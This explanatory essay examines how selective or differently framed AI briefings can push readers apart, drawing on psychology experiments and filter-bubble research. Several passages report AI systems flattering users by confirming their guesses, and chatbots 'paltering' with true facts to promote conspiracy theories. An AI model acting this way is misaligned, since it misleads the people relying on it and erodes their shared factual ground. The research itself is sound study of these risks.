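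Truth Search's citations were a misleading guide to its politics. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but its answers scored as liberal on both quizzes. Brookings attributes this to Perplexity, the search-based AI system that powers Truth Search and draws on a wide range of sources.

The quizzes are a rough measure. Grok had moved to the right on one of them since an earlier test, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. Neither the quiz results nor the slant scores in the Princeton audit show which facts a chatbot would leave out of a briefing.

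### National models

States can divide people's sources of information more thoroughly than companies can, because they can ban the alternatives. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) reports that the Russian government has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Even so, a model doesn't always favor its home government. In March 2025, Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral to rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin higher than the Western models did, and it rated Xi more favorably in Chinese than in English. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and regions in the study. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

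This is probably because models take on much of the outlook of their training data, and 46% of the documents in DeepSeek's were in English. Guardrails, the rules that developers add to restrict answers, can make models differ. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Xi, its intermediate reasoning included a reminder to avoid commenting on China's domestic policies. The models dated from early 2025, and rating a leader is a different task from writing a briefing on a treaty. Still, the results suggest that overlapping training data makes national models more alike, and that deliberate restrictions account for some of the remaining differences.

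Asmolov is more worried about national models as fact-checkers. He cites journalists' tests in which Russian models censored questions about the war in Ukraine and about Chinese politics, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. He argues that if each state builds its own models into its fact-checking, the systems will generate "incompatible truths". He calls this epistemic fragmentation too, but he means contradictory verdicts more than people's inability to see what others have read.

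The two sides would lose their shared test. If the town's river were a national border, each country's negotiators could put a disputed flood figure through their own AI system and return with an official ruling that the other side's figure was false. This is a prediction, and Asmolov calls the existing evidence partial. Most of his examples involve refusals and official narratives on sensitive subjects in Russia and China. A refusal is at least easy to notice, and the tests of these models don't show whether they would slant their answers to a routine technical question about a river.

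### The case for role-fitted briefings

Tailoring a briefing to the reader's job is often sensible. The engineer designing the foundations needs the full range of flood estimates. A finance minister deciding whether to subsidise the barrier needs to know the costs of upkeep and borrowing, while the resident needs to know how high the water might rise in her street. One document for all of them would be long, and each reader would probably skip most of it, which is also a form of selection. Human advisers have always tailored their advice for this reason. After two years of work on DBT's tools, Dennen and Chernbumroong concluded that the most valuable AI applications in government are not the most general ones.

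This argument justifies less tailoring than it seems to. The mayor and the opposition leader both have to decide whether the barrier is worth the money, so they need much the same facts. Their jobs might justify a different order or level of detail, but not a page for the mayor that omits the opposite bank. If two readers would get each other's briefings after swapping opinions but keeping their jobs, the system is tailoring to opinion.

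AI also removes some practical limits on tailoring. An official who needs half a day to write a one-page briefing will probably write one and send it to everybody. An AI system can write another version in seconds, so saving effort is no longer a reason to send everyone the same one. When readers get separate briefings, any two of them may have been told different things, so the number of possible mismatches grows faster than the number of readers. Four readers make six pairs, and a council of thirty makes 435.

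A human adviser may also know what other people have been told. A town clerk who briefs both the finance department and the engineer will probably notice if she gives one the high flood estimate and the other the low one, and either can ask her about it. Separate chatbot accounts have no equivalent of the clerk, even when they use the same model, because each conversation is normally confidential. The loss is greatest where people used to share an adviser. It is smaller between political parties, whose aides never knew what the other side's aides had told their own leader.

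No one knows how much officials' AI briefings differ. No published evaluation of these tools compares what two officials read about the same issue, and outsiders can't easily reconstruct it. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that UK departments have said they keep no record of the prompts staff typed into Redbox. According to DSIT's own record for Redbox, the data was stored for 30 days, but not even administrators could see it.

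The UK Ministry of Defence doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output, as Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. A defence minister who suspected that two submissions relied on conflicting AI briefings would have to ask the people who wrote the submissions.

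## How true but selective briefings produce different beliefs

Even without records of what officials read, we can work out how far apart two accurate briefings could push their readers' beliefs. Psychologists have also spent decades testing how people respond to one-sided accounts.

### Ten findings about the flood barrier

Suppose the flood-barrier study contains ten findings, five in favour of building and five against. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they are independent and equally strong. A favourable finding is twice as likely to turn up if the barrier is worth building as if it isn't, so it doubles the odds that the barrier is worth building. An unfavourable finding halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable findings should end at odds of

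2^f × (1/2)^u = 2^(f − u) to 1.

With all ten findings, the odds are still 1 to 1, or 50%. But a one-page briefing has room for only five. The mayor's page has four favourable findings and one unfavourable one, so the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. The opposition leader's page has one favourable finding and four unfavourable ones, so the odds are 1 to 8, or 11%. The two readers' estimates differ by 78 percentage points, even though every sentence on both pages is true and each page includes a finding that favours the other side.

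The 89% is reasonable if the mayor's AI system drew five findings at random. But if he knows that it always gives him four favourable findings and one unfavourable one when the study contains them, he can infer from that balance only that the study had at least four favourable findings and at least one unfavourable one. If the barrier is worth building, each finding has a two-in-three chance of being favourable, and a set of ten will meet both minimums 96% of the time. If the barrier isn't worth building, each has a one-in-three chance, and the set will meet them 44% of the time. He should therefore multiply his odds by 0.96/0.44, or about 2.2, which raises his estimate to 69%. By the same reasoning, the opposition leader's estimate should be 31%. Even if both allow perfectly for the selection, they close only about half of the gap between their estimates.

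The mayor would also find it hard to know how much to adjust for the selection. If he believed that his system includes every favourable finding plus one unfavourable one, he would infer from the four favourable findings that the other six were all unfavourable, and his estimate should then be 20%. The same page can justify 89%, 69% or 20%, depending on how the system chose the findings, and the mayor usually cannot find out how it did.

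Real findings overlap and differ in strength, so real gaps would be less tidy. The findings on price and upkeep might both depend on one engineer's cost estimate, and a reader who counts them as separate evidence will overreact. Someone would have to show both readers the missing findings to bring them directly to 50%, although hearing each other's conclusions can also sometimes close the gap.

### When the selection follows the reader's guess

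In a conversation, a chatbot can choose its examples to fit what the user has just said. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who reasons perfectly except for assuming that the examples are a fair sample. The user holds beliefs p(h) about the possible hypotheses *h*, and states a guess *h\** drawn in proportion to those beliefs. The chatbot then produces an example from p(d | h\*), meaning the kind of example that would be typical if the guess were true. Averaged over all possible guesses and examples, the user's new beliefs are the same as the old ones:

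E[p(h | d)] = p(h).

In a hypothetical town, everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the barrier is worth building. Half of the residents guess that it is, and their chatbots give each of them one finding, which has a two-in-three chance of being favourable. Their average belief rises to 56%. The other half guess the opposite, and their average falls to 44%. The town's average is still 50%, so the residents as a group have learned nothing about the barrier, but the two halves' beliefs have moved apart. If the residents stick to their guesses and keep asking, each half will become increasingly certain.

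Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. When the chatbot took the sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it was told to confirm their guesses, 8.4% did, although every sequence it was meant to show them also satisfied the real rule. Participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 without those instructions did no better, at 5.9%, and it inflated their confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

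The explanation is probably incomplete. If it were complete, a chatbot told to contradict people's guesses should have helped a great deal, but only 14.1% of its users found the rule, not significantly more than with the confirming chatbot. The task was also a number puzzle with one right answer and no political content, so the results may not apply to briefings on political questions.

### Do people allow for the missing side?

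Readers often know that an account is one-sided. The mayor would expect a page from a construction company to favour construction. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people who know this adjust enough for it. In the first experiment, 137 students read short descriptions of six legal disputes adapted from real cases. A "jury" group read both sides' arguments in every case and voted. The other students read either the background alone or the background with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

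The researchers tried to make it easy for students to allow for the arguments they hadn't read. They reminded students at every case that the jurors had read more, and the missing arguments were easy to guess because they used only facts from the background. Even so, students who read the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read the defendant's side predicted 9.5. The jurors' own predictions averaged 11.3.

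The one-sided readers were also more confident than the jurors. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and the one-sided readers' ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. Their ranges should have been wider than the jurors', because they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the jury's reaction to them. Despite their narrower ranges, readers of the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, and readers of the defendant's side were about as accurate.

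A gap of 2.8 votes out of 20 is modest, and the difference in confidence is small. But the gap varied a lot between cases. It was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jury was nearly unanimous. Issues that reach a council or a referendum probably more often have strong arguments on both sides.

A second experiment checked that voting first had not affected the jurors' predictions. In the third, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers in two of the cases, with each side speaking for nearly four minutes. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9. The two one-sided groups differed by nearly 5 votes, compared with about 3.6 for written versions of the same two cases. Longer and more fluent cases may therefore be harder to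 discount, and AI systems can write such cases very cheaply.

In the fourth experiment, one extra question reduced the bias. Before making their predictions, half of the 149 students were asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the group without the question. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they apparently hadn't thought about the other side, rather than having a low opinion of it. An AI system could easily put the same question at the top of a briefing, though Brenner and colleagues tested it only on predictions about juries.

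Readers can also split into two very different groups that an average doesn't show. In an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, participants had to estimate a number from six signals but saw only those of players in their own group. Players were grouped by whether their signal was high or low. According to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), most people either completely ignored this sorting or fully corrected for it, with few in between. If briefings work the same way, some readers of the mayor's page would believe 89% and others 69%, and hardly anyone would hold the average belief.

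Brenner's students all knew that something was missing, but a reader of an AI briefing may not. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that closely resembles the flood-barrier case. The researchers told 1,261 Americans about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The researchers gave the other participants only one side's arguments and the neutral point, and did not tell them that anything was missing.

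In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who read the case against, a gap of about 65 points. Both groups felt they had as much of the information they needed as the control group did, and they were more confident in their decisions (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). Both also expected about two thirds of other people to choose as they had, and people who expect agreement have little reason to ask what others have read.

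Half of the one-sided readers then got a second article with the missing arguments. About a third of these readers changed their recommendation, although Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would stick. These changes brought both groups back to roughly the control group's rate. The effect of a selective briefing seems to be reversible, at least over a few minutes and on a subject where nobody has a stake, though it is hard for readers to realise that they have seen only one side.

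### Different wording for the same facts

Two briefings can also present the same findings differently. In equivalence framing, the two versions are logically identical. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic experiment, in which students imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die.

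Tversky and Kahneman explain this by how people value gains and losses. Each extra life saved adds less value than the one before, so 200 certain survivors seem worth more than a one-third chance of 600. The harm felt from each extra death also shrinks, which makes 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. People therefore avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. By this reasoning, a council told how many homes the barrier would save should favor a certain but partial solution more than a council told how many homes the river would still flood.

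Emphasis framing stresses different considerations in each version, so the two versions are not logically equivalent. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed participants one of two local television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service replicated the result. The frames seem to have worked by changing how important people thought public order was.

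In politics, people usually hear more than one frame. When the mayor talks about the homes that the barrier would protect, the opposition leader talks about debt, and a voter who follows the debate hears both. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined the results of 138 political framing experiments and found that framing changes attitudes, but only slightly when people are exposed to competing frames.

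A private briefing can remove that competition. The opposition leader can answer the mayor's speech because she hears it, but she can't answer a page that an AI system wrote for one resident. Her frame reaches her supporters, the mayor's reaches his, and each influences its readers mostly unopposed. An AI system can instead put both frames on the same page, and a user can ask for the opposing case in a few seconds. But the experiment on the school merger suggests that many users won't ask, because they already feel sufficiently informed.

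### Experiments with AI systems

The studies of juries, schools and rallies used text and video made by people, while more recent experiments use AI-written accounts. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary stressing the benefits, one stressing the harms, or, for a control group, no summary. Compared with the control group, the benefit and harm summaries each moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, in opposite directions, so the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on the same issue. Only the harm summary significantly affected opinions about public policy, shifting them by 0.23 standard deviations.

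In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs about whether something had happened, rather than attitudes. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true on a 100-point scale, and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory.

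With a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. On average, the truth had no clear advantage, although arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes. Participants considered the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

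In a third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing against the theories hardly changed, at about 11 points. When it was told to argue for them, its effect fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.55 points. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of these conversations in which it did not advocate for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the ordinary version's effect.

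The persuasion that remained under the accuracy instruction is the most direct evidence on selective briefings. With the instruction, only 5.9% of the chatbot's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without it. Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining persuasion to "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context or pair two true claims to imply a third. An accuracy instruction therefore prevents false claims much better than it prevents the selective use of true ones.

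After a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims and disclosed that it had misled them, participants believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation. This might not help a reader of the mayor's page, which has no false claims to rebut. A correction there would have to supply the missing findings, as Gehlbach's second article did.

Some newer models refuse this kind of task. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The difference suggests that developers can prevent such misuse. But paltering in favor of a flood barrier would look like ordinary advocacy, so a model would have much less reason to refuse.

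These participants had chosen subjects on which they were undecided, which probably made them easier to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' answers to questions. Participants who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers, but those with little confidence were about as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. Someone who asks for a briefing on an unfamiliar issue usually has little confidence in their view of it.

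Despite all of this, the largest test of chatbots in ordinary research suggests that they don't make people's factual beliefs diverge. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK look into political issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount, and the chatbot users took 6–10% less time.

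The researchers then ran a second trial with 1,711 people. Some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed either to support their existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what they believed afterwards. This is surprising because Costello and colleagues found 12-point shifts with the same model.

Participants in the two experiments had very different tasks. Luettgau's participants were checking whether particular statements were true, so they had a reason to ask about exactly the facts the researchers later tested them on. Costello's participants were discussing one uncertain theory with a chatbot whose only aim was to change their minds about it. A mayor who asks an assistant to check the number of homes across the river resembles Luettgau's participants, while one who asks for a page on the barrier is somewhere between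 the two groups because he lets the system choose the facts. Luettgau's test also covered only statements the researchers chose, so two people could score equally well and still have different ideas about which other facts exist. The study used short sessions, four issues and models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the effects of long-run exposure.

Warnings may help people discount a slanted briefing. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased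 against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16–40%). These participants also wrote more and argued back more. A milder warning of the same kind cut persuasion by 23%.

A warning is therefore a weak remedy, since nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained. The arguments it weakened were accurate, so people who read the warning kept more of their misconception. A general notice that AI systems can be biased, and that developers try to correct for it, reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. But the Princeton audit found that personalised answers tend to lean towards the user's own party, and few people are suspicious of a source that seems to be on their side. The strong warning also made people less willing to support politicians using AI to gather information on policy, which is relevant to officials'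 briefings.

### When a frame changes beliefs about the facts

Two people can read different frames and still agree on every fact. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, anyone who reads that 200 of 600 people will live can work out that 400 will die. The two groups would presumably have given the same death toll if asked, and differed only in which programme they preferred. Viewers of the two stories about the Klan could likewise agree that a rally took place and might turn violent, but disagree about how much the risk of violence mattered compared with free speech. People in this position can argue about their priorities from a shared factual baseline.

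A frame may also affect people's opinions without affecting how they respond to new facts. In the experiments in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the wording of a statement changed how much people initially supported it on two topics, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts. When people then received evidence, the wording did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds on any topic. If this holds more widely, two people who read differently framed briefings should shift their opinions by similar amounts when given the missing findings, but they might still disagree.

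Frames do change factual beliefs when the reader can't work out one version from the other. A homeowner who reads only the 2% yearly flood risk, and can't convert it into a thirty-year figure, may believe that a flood during the mortgage is very unlikely. The same happens when emphasis on one consideration leaves no room for another. If a page about protecting the old town never mentions the 60 homes across the river, its reader has different facts as well as a different priority. Stated confidence can also have this effect, because a reader who sees only that the risk "will double" can't recover the consultant's range.

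The town could find out which kind of difference it has by asking the mayor and the opposition leader the same factual questions after they have read their pages. It could ask how many homes are at risk on each bank, how likely a flood is before 2050, and how sure the consultant is of that estimate. If their answers match, they disagree about what matters. If the mayor doesn't know about the 60 homes, someone needs to show him the rest of the study before he votes.

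## What research on filter bubbles found about personalised information

People worried that personalised information would divide the public long before AI briefings existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since 2001, most recently in *#Republic* (2017), that in a democracy citizens should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, and most of them should have some experiences in common. In his view, perfectly tailored news would remove both. The worry's usual name comes from *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the activist Eli Pariser. He pointed out that a partisan cable channel has many viewers, whereas each person is alone in a filter bubble, can't see how it works and never chose to enter it.

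The filter bubble hypothesis is right only if personalisation narrows what people see, the narrower selection changes what they believe, and those changes add up to a divided public. Researchers have run large tests of the first two claims on search engines and social media, but the third is much harder to test.

### What personalisation does to people's information

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, compared what Google showed people with what they chose to read. Around the US elections, 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020 installed a browser extension that saved their search results. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which news sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. They scored each site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1,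 if only Republicans did.

In the results that Google showed, the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were 0.062 points apart in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. They were further apart in the results they clicked (0.106 and 0.096) and furthest apart in everything they visited (0.206 and 0.134). The 2020 gap in search results was comparable to the gap between the Washington Post and the New York Times, while the gap in overall browsing was more like that between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. Most of the narrowing in the range of information people saw therefore came from their own choices. In 2020, strong Republicans' results differed slightly from independents', but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of the searches.

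Like the slant scores for chatbots, these scores can't show whether people learned the same facts. Each score is for a whole news site, so two stories from one newspaper get the same score even if one is about the 900 homes and the other is about the town's debts.

Facebook users see more from sources that share their politics than from sources that oppose them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed data on all US adults who were active on Facebook in summer 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of what they saw from their own side, and explicitly political posts made up 7% of the median user's feed. People choose their own friends, pages and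 groups, so these figures don't show how much of the imbalance comes from Facebook's algorithm.

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could switch between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Researchers could therefore separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' choices about whom to follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred users. In the chronological feeds, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content for Democrats and 52.4% for Republicans and independents. In the algorithmic feeds, the shares were 9.3% and 54.2%. The gap between the groups was 47 percentage points in the chronological feeds and about 45 in the algorithmic feeds.

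By this measure, X's algorithm tilted everyone's feed slightly to the right and did not push the two sides apart, although it promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. That drop may matter more than the tilt for a shared factual baseline, since people with opposing politics can follow the same news organisation.

Reviews of the wider literature also cast doubt on the first claim. Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis and concluded that echo chambers are much rarer than people commonly assume. In an echo chamber, people mostly see views like their own, often because of whom they choose to follow.

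Yet individual studies often disagree. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 129 studies to find out why, and traced much of the disagreement to the methods used. They found that studies of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, often support the echo-chamber hypothesis, as do studies that use computational methods on online data. Studies of what people see across all their media, including surveys, tend not to support it.

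Both kinds of study can be right about the same town. A map of who reposts whom might show two tight clusters, one around the mayor and one around the opposition leader, even though members of both read the same local newspaper. The map is good evidence of whom people talk to, but a researcher who wants to know whether the two groups share any facts also has to look at what they read.

### What changing a feed does to beliefs

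Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment in a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, they ranked posts from like-minded sources lower for about half of 23,377 consenting users. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Some of the posts that replaced them came from the other side, but more came from sources with no clear leaning.

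The researchers then compared eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also checked 272 combinations of subgroup and outcome, in case an effect was small on average but large in some groups, such as the most ideological users. None of those effects was significant either.

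In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmically ranked ones during the same election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

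Critics had claimed that video recommendations lead viewers to extreme views. To test this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, up to four times. Each time, some were offered two videos from each side of the issue, while others were offered three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the opposing side.

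The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The few significant effects were shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, all in one of the three experiments. A fourth experiment showed some participants increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. Their opinions changed no more than those of people whose videos stayed equally extreme.

These recommendations did not greatly change what people chose to watch, however. Liberals shown the slanted version chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often, a difference of a quarter to half a video over four choices. The experiment is strong evidence that a modest change in recommendations has little immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about what happens to people who see only one side.

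Two experiments on X changed participants' opinions or feelings. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In summer 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. The study included 1,256 people and lasted ten days, with feeds changed only in the last seven.

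Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of growth in American partisan hostility. The estimates are uncertain, and the 2.1-point difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1. Still, the researchers added only about eleven posts a day to the feeds of those who saw more hostile posts, and most participants noticed no effect of the extension.

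The results probably differ from those of the Facebook experiment because the researchers moved different kinds of posts. Nyhan and colleagues moved everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts with a specific kind of political message. They moved such posts down from either side, though the posts they added matched the participant's own politics. If this explanation is right, the content of a message matters more than the politics of its source.

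Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's existing algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, depending on the topic. Of those switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Hostility between the parties did not change. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

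### Why small effects don't show that personalisation is harmless

Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* suggests, based on the Meta experiments, that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". That is one possible reading, but Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, draws a narrower lesson about the limits of changing feeds as a way to reduce polarisation. The experiments tested a remedy on people who had already used the platforms for years, and changing their feeds for three months can't show how much the algorithms had already contributed to their polarisation.

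The X experiment suggests how an algorithm could keep influencing users after they switch it off. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. A long-time user who switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain why the chronological feeds in the Meta study had no political effect. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, only 24% of their participants, may react differently to the same posts.

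The effect of personalised information also depends on the subject. By autumn 2020, most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, so a different mix of Facebook posts could add little. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that recommendations might have more effect on less prominent issues, where opinions are easier to change. A flood barrier is such an issue, because few residents would have had any opinion about the water level on the opposite bank before the consultant's study.

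Short experiments can also miss effects that accumulate. Philine Widmer, a co-author of the X study, told PsyPost that its effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared after just seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Multiplying the seven-week figure would not give a reliable long-term estimate, because many effects of persuasion fade. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

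A small shift in opinion can decide a vote. Suppose the town is evenly split on the barrier and opinions follow a bell curve. If everyone's opinion shifted the same way by 0.12 standard deviations, the largest effect in the X study, a 50–50 vote would become roughly 55–45. If each half of the town instead moved that far towards its own side, the vote would stay at 50–50, but the two halves would be 0.24 standard deviations further apart.

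The third part of the hypothesis concerns the public as a whole, and experiments that compare individuals can't test it well. For example, feeds that reward outrage might lead a mayor and an opposition leader to attack each other more often. Hearing the attacks might make every resident ten points colder towards the other side, and reading a hostile feed might make its users another two points colder. An experiment that gave half of those users a calmer feed would find only the two-point effect, because both halves would still hear the attacks. The real effect of such attacks is unknown and could be zero. Liu and colleagues mention a similar gap in their own design, which held the supply of videos fixed, although people make the videos that recommendations reward.

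The main results of these experiments also concern opinions and feelings. They provide little evidence about epistemic fragmentation, because two residents could hold identical opinions without either knowing what the other has read.

### How far the findings apply to AI briefings

A feed ranks items that other people can also open, but an AI briefing is a new text that perhaps only one person will read. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predict that everyone will end up in a private filter bubble, because language models can cheaply write a separate article for each reader. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that society could break up into countless bubbles of one person and one AI system, each with its own criteria for what counts as true. Neither prediction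 is based on measurements.

A briefing also merges its sources. A feed shows the name of an outlet or a friend beside each post, so readers can discount the ones they distrust. A briefing can put a finding from the consultant and a claim from a campaign website in consecutive sentences, in the same calm tone. Even if the AI system lists its sources at the end, readers have to open them to find out what it took from each. This merging also makes briefings harder to study. Robertson and colleagues could score a page of search results by the outlets on it, but a similar score for a briefing would miss most of what matters.

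The amount of exposure also differs, since politics took up 7% of the median Facebook feed, whereas a briefing on the barrier is entirely about the barrier. Its reader has also asked for it, perhaps the night before a vote. In the YouTube experiment, the researchers chose the first video at random for participants with moderate views. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then had slanted recommendations ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. A briefing is more like that first video than the recommendations, because the system supplies the content itself. The weak effects of recommendations may therefore understate the effects of briefings.

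Even non-political personalisation could change the facts people receive. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should train models to fit individuals, because a model trained on averaged preferences suits almost nobody. She considers filter bubbles a real but manageable risk, provided the same safety limits apply to all users. Many of her examples are harmless, such as a novice who wants simpler terms than an expert. But she also accepts that users can legitimately differ in whether they prefer confident assertions or answers that acknowledge uncertainty. In the flood-barrier town, respecting this preference could by itself give the mayor and the engineer different forecasts, although neither had asked for different ones.

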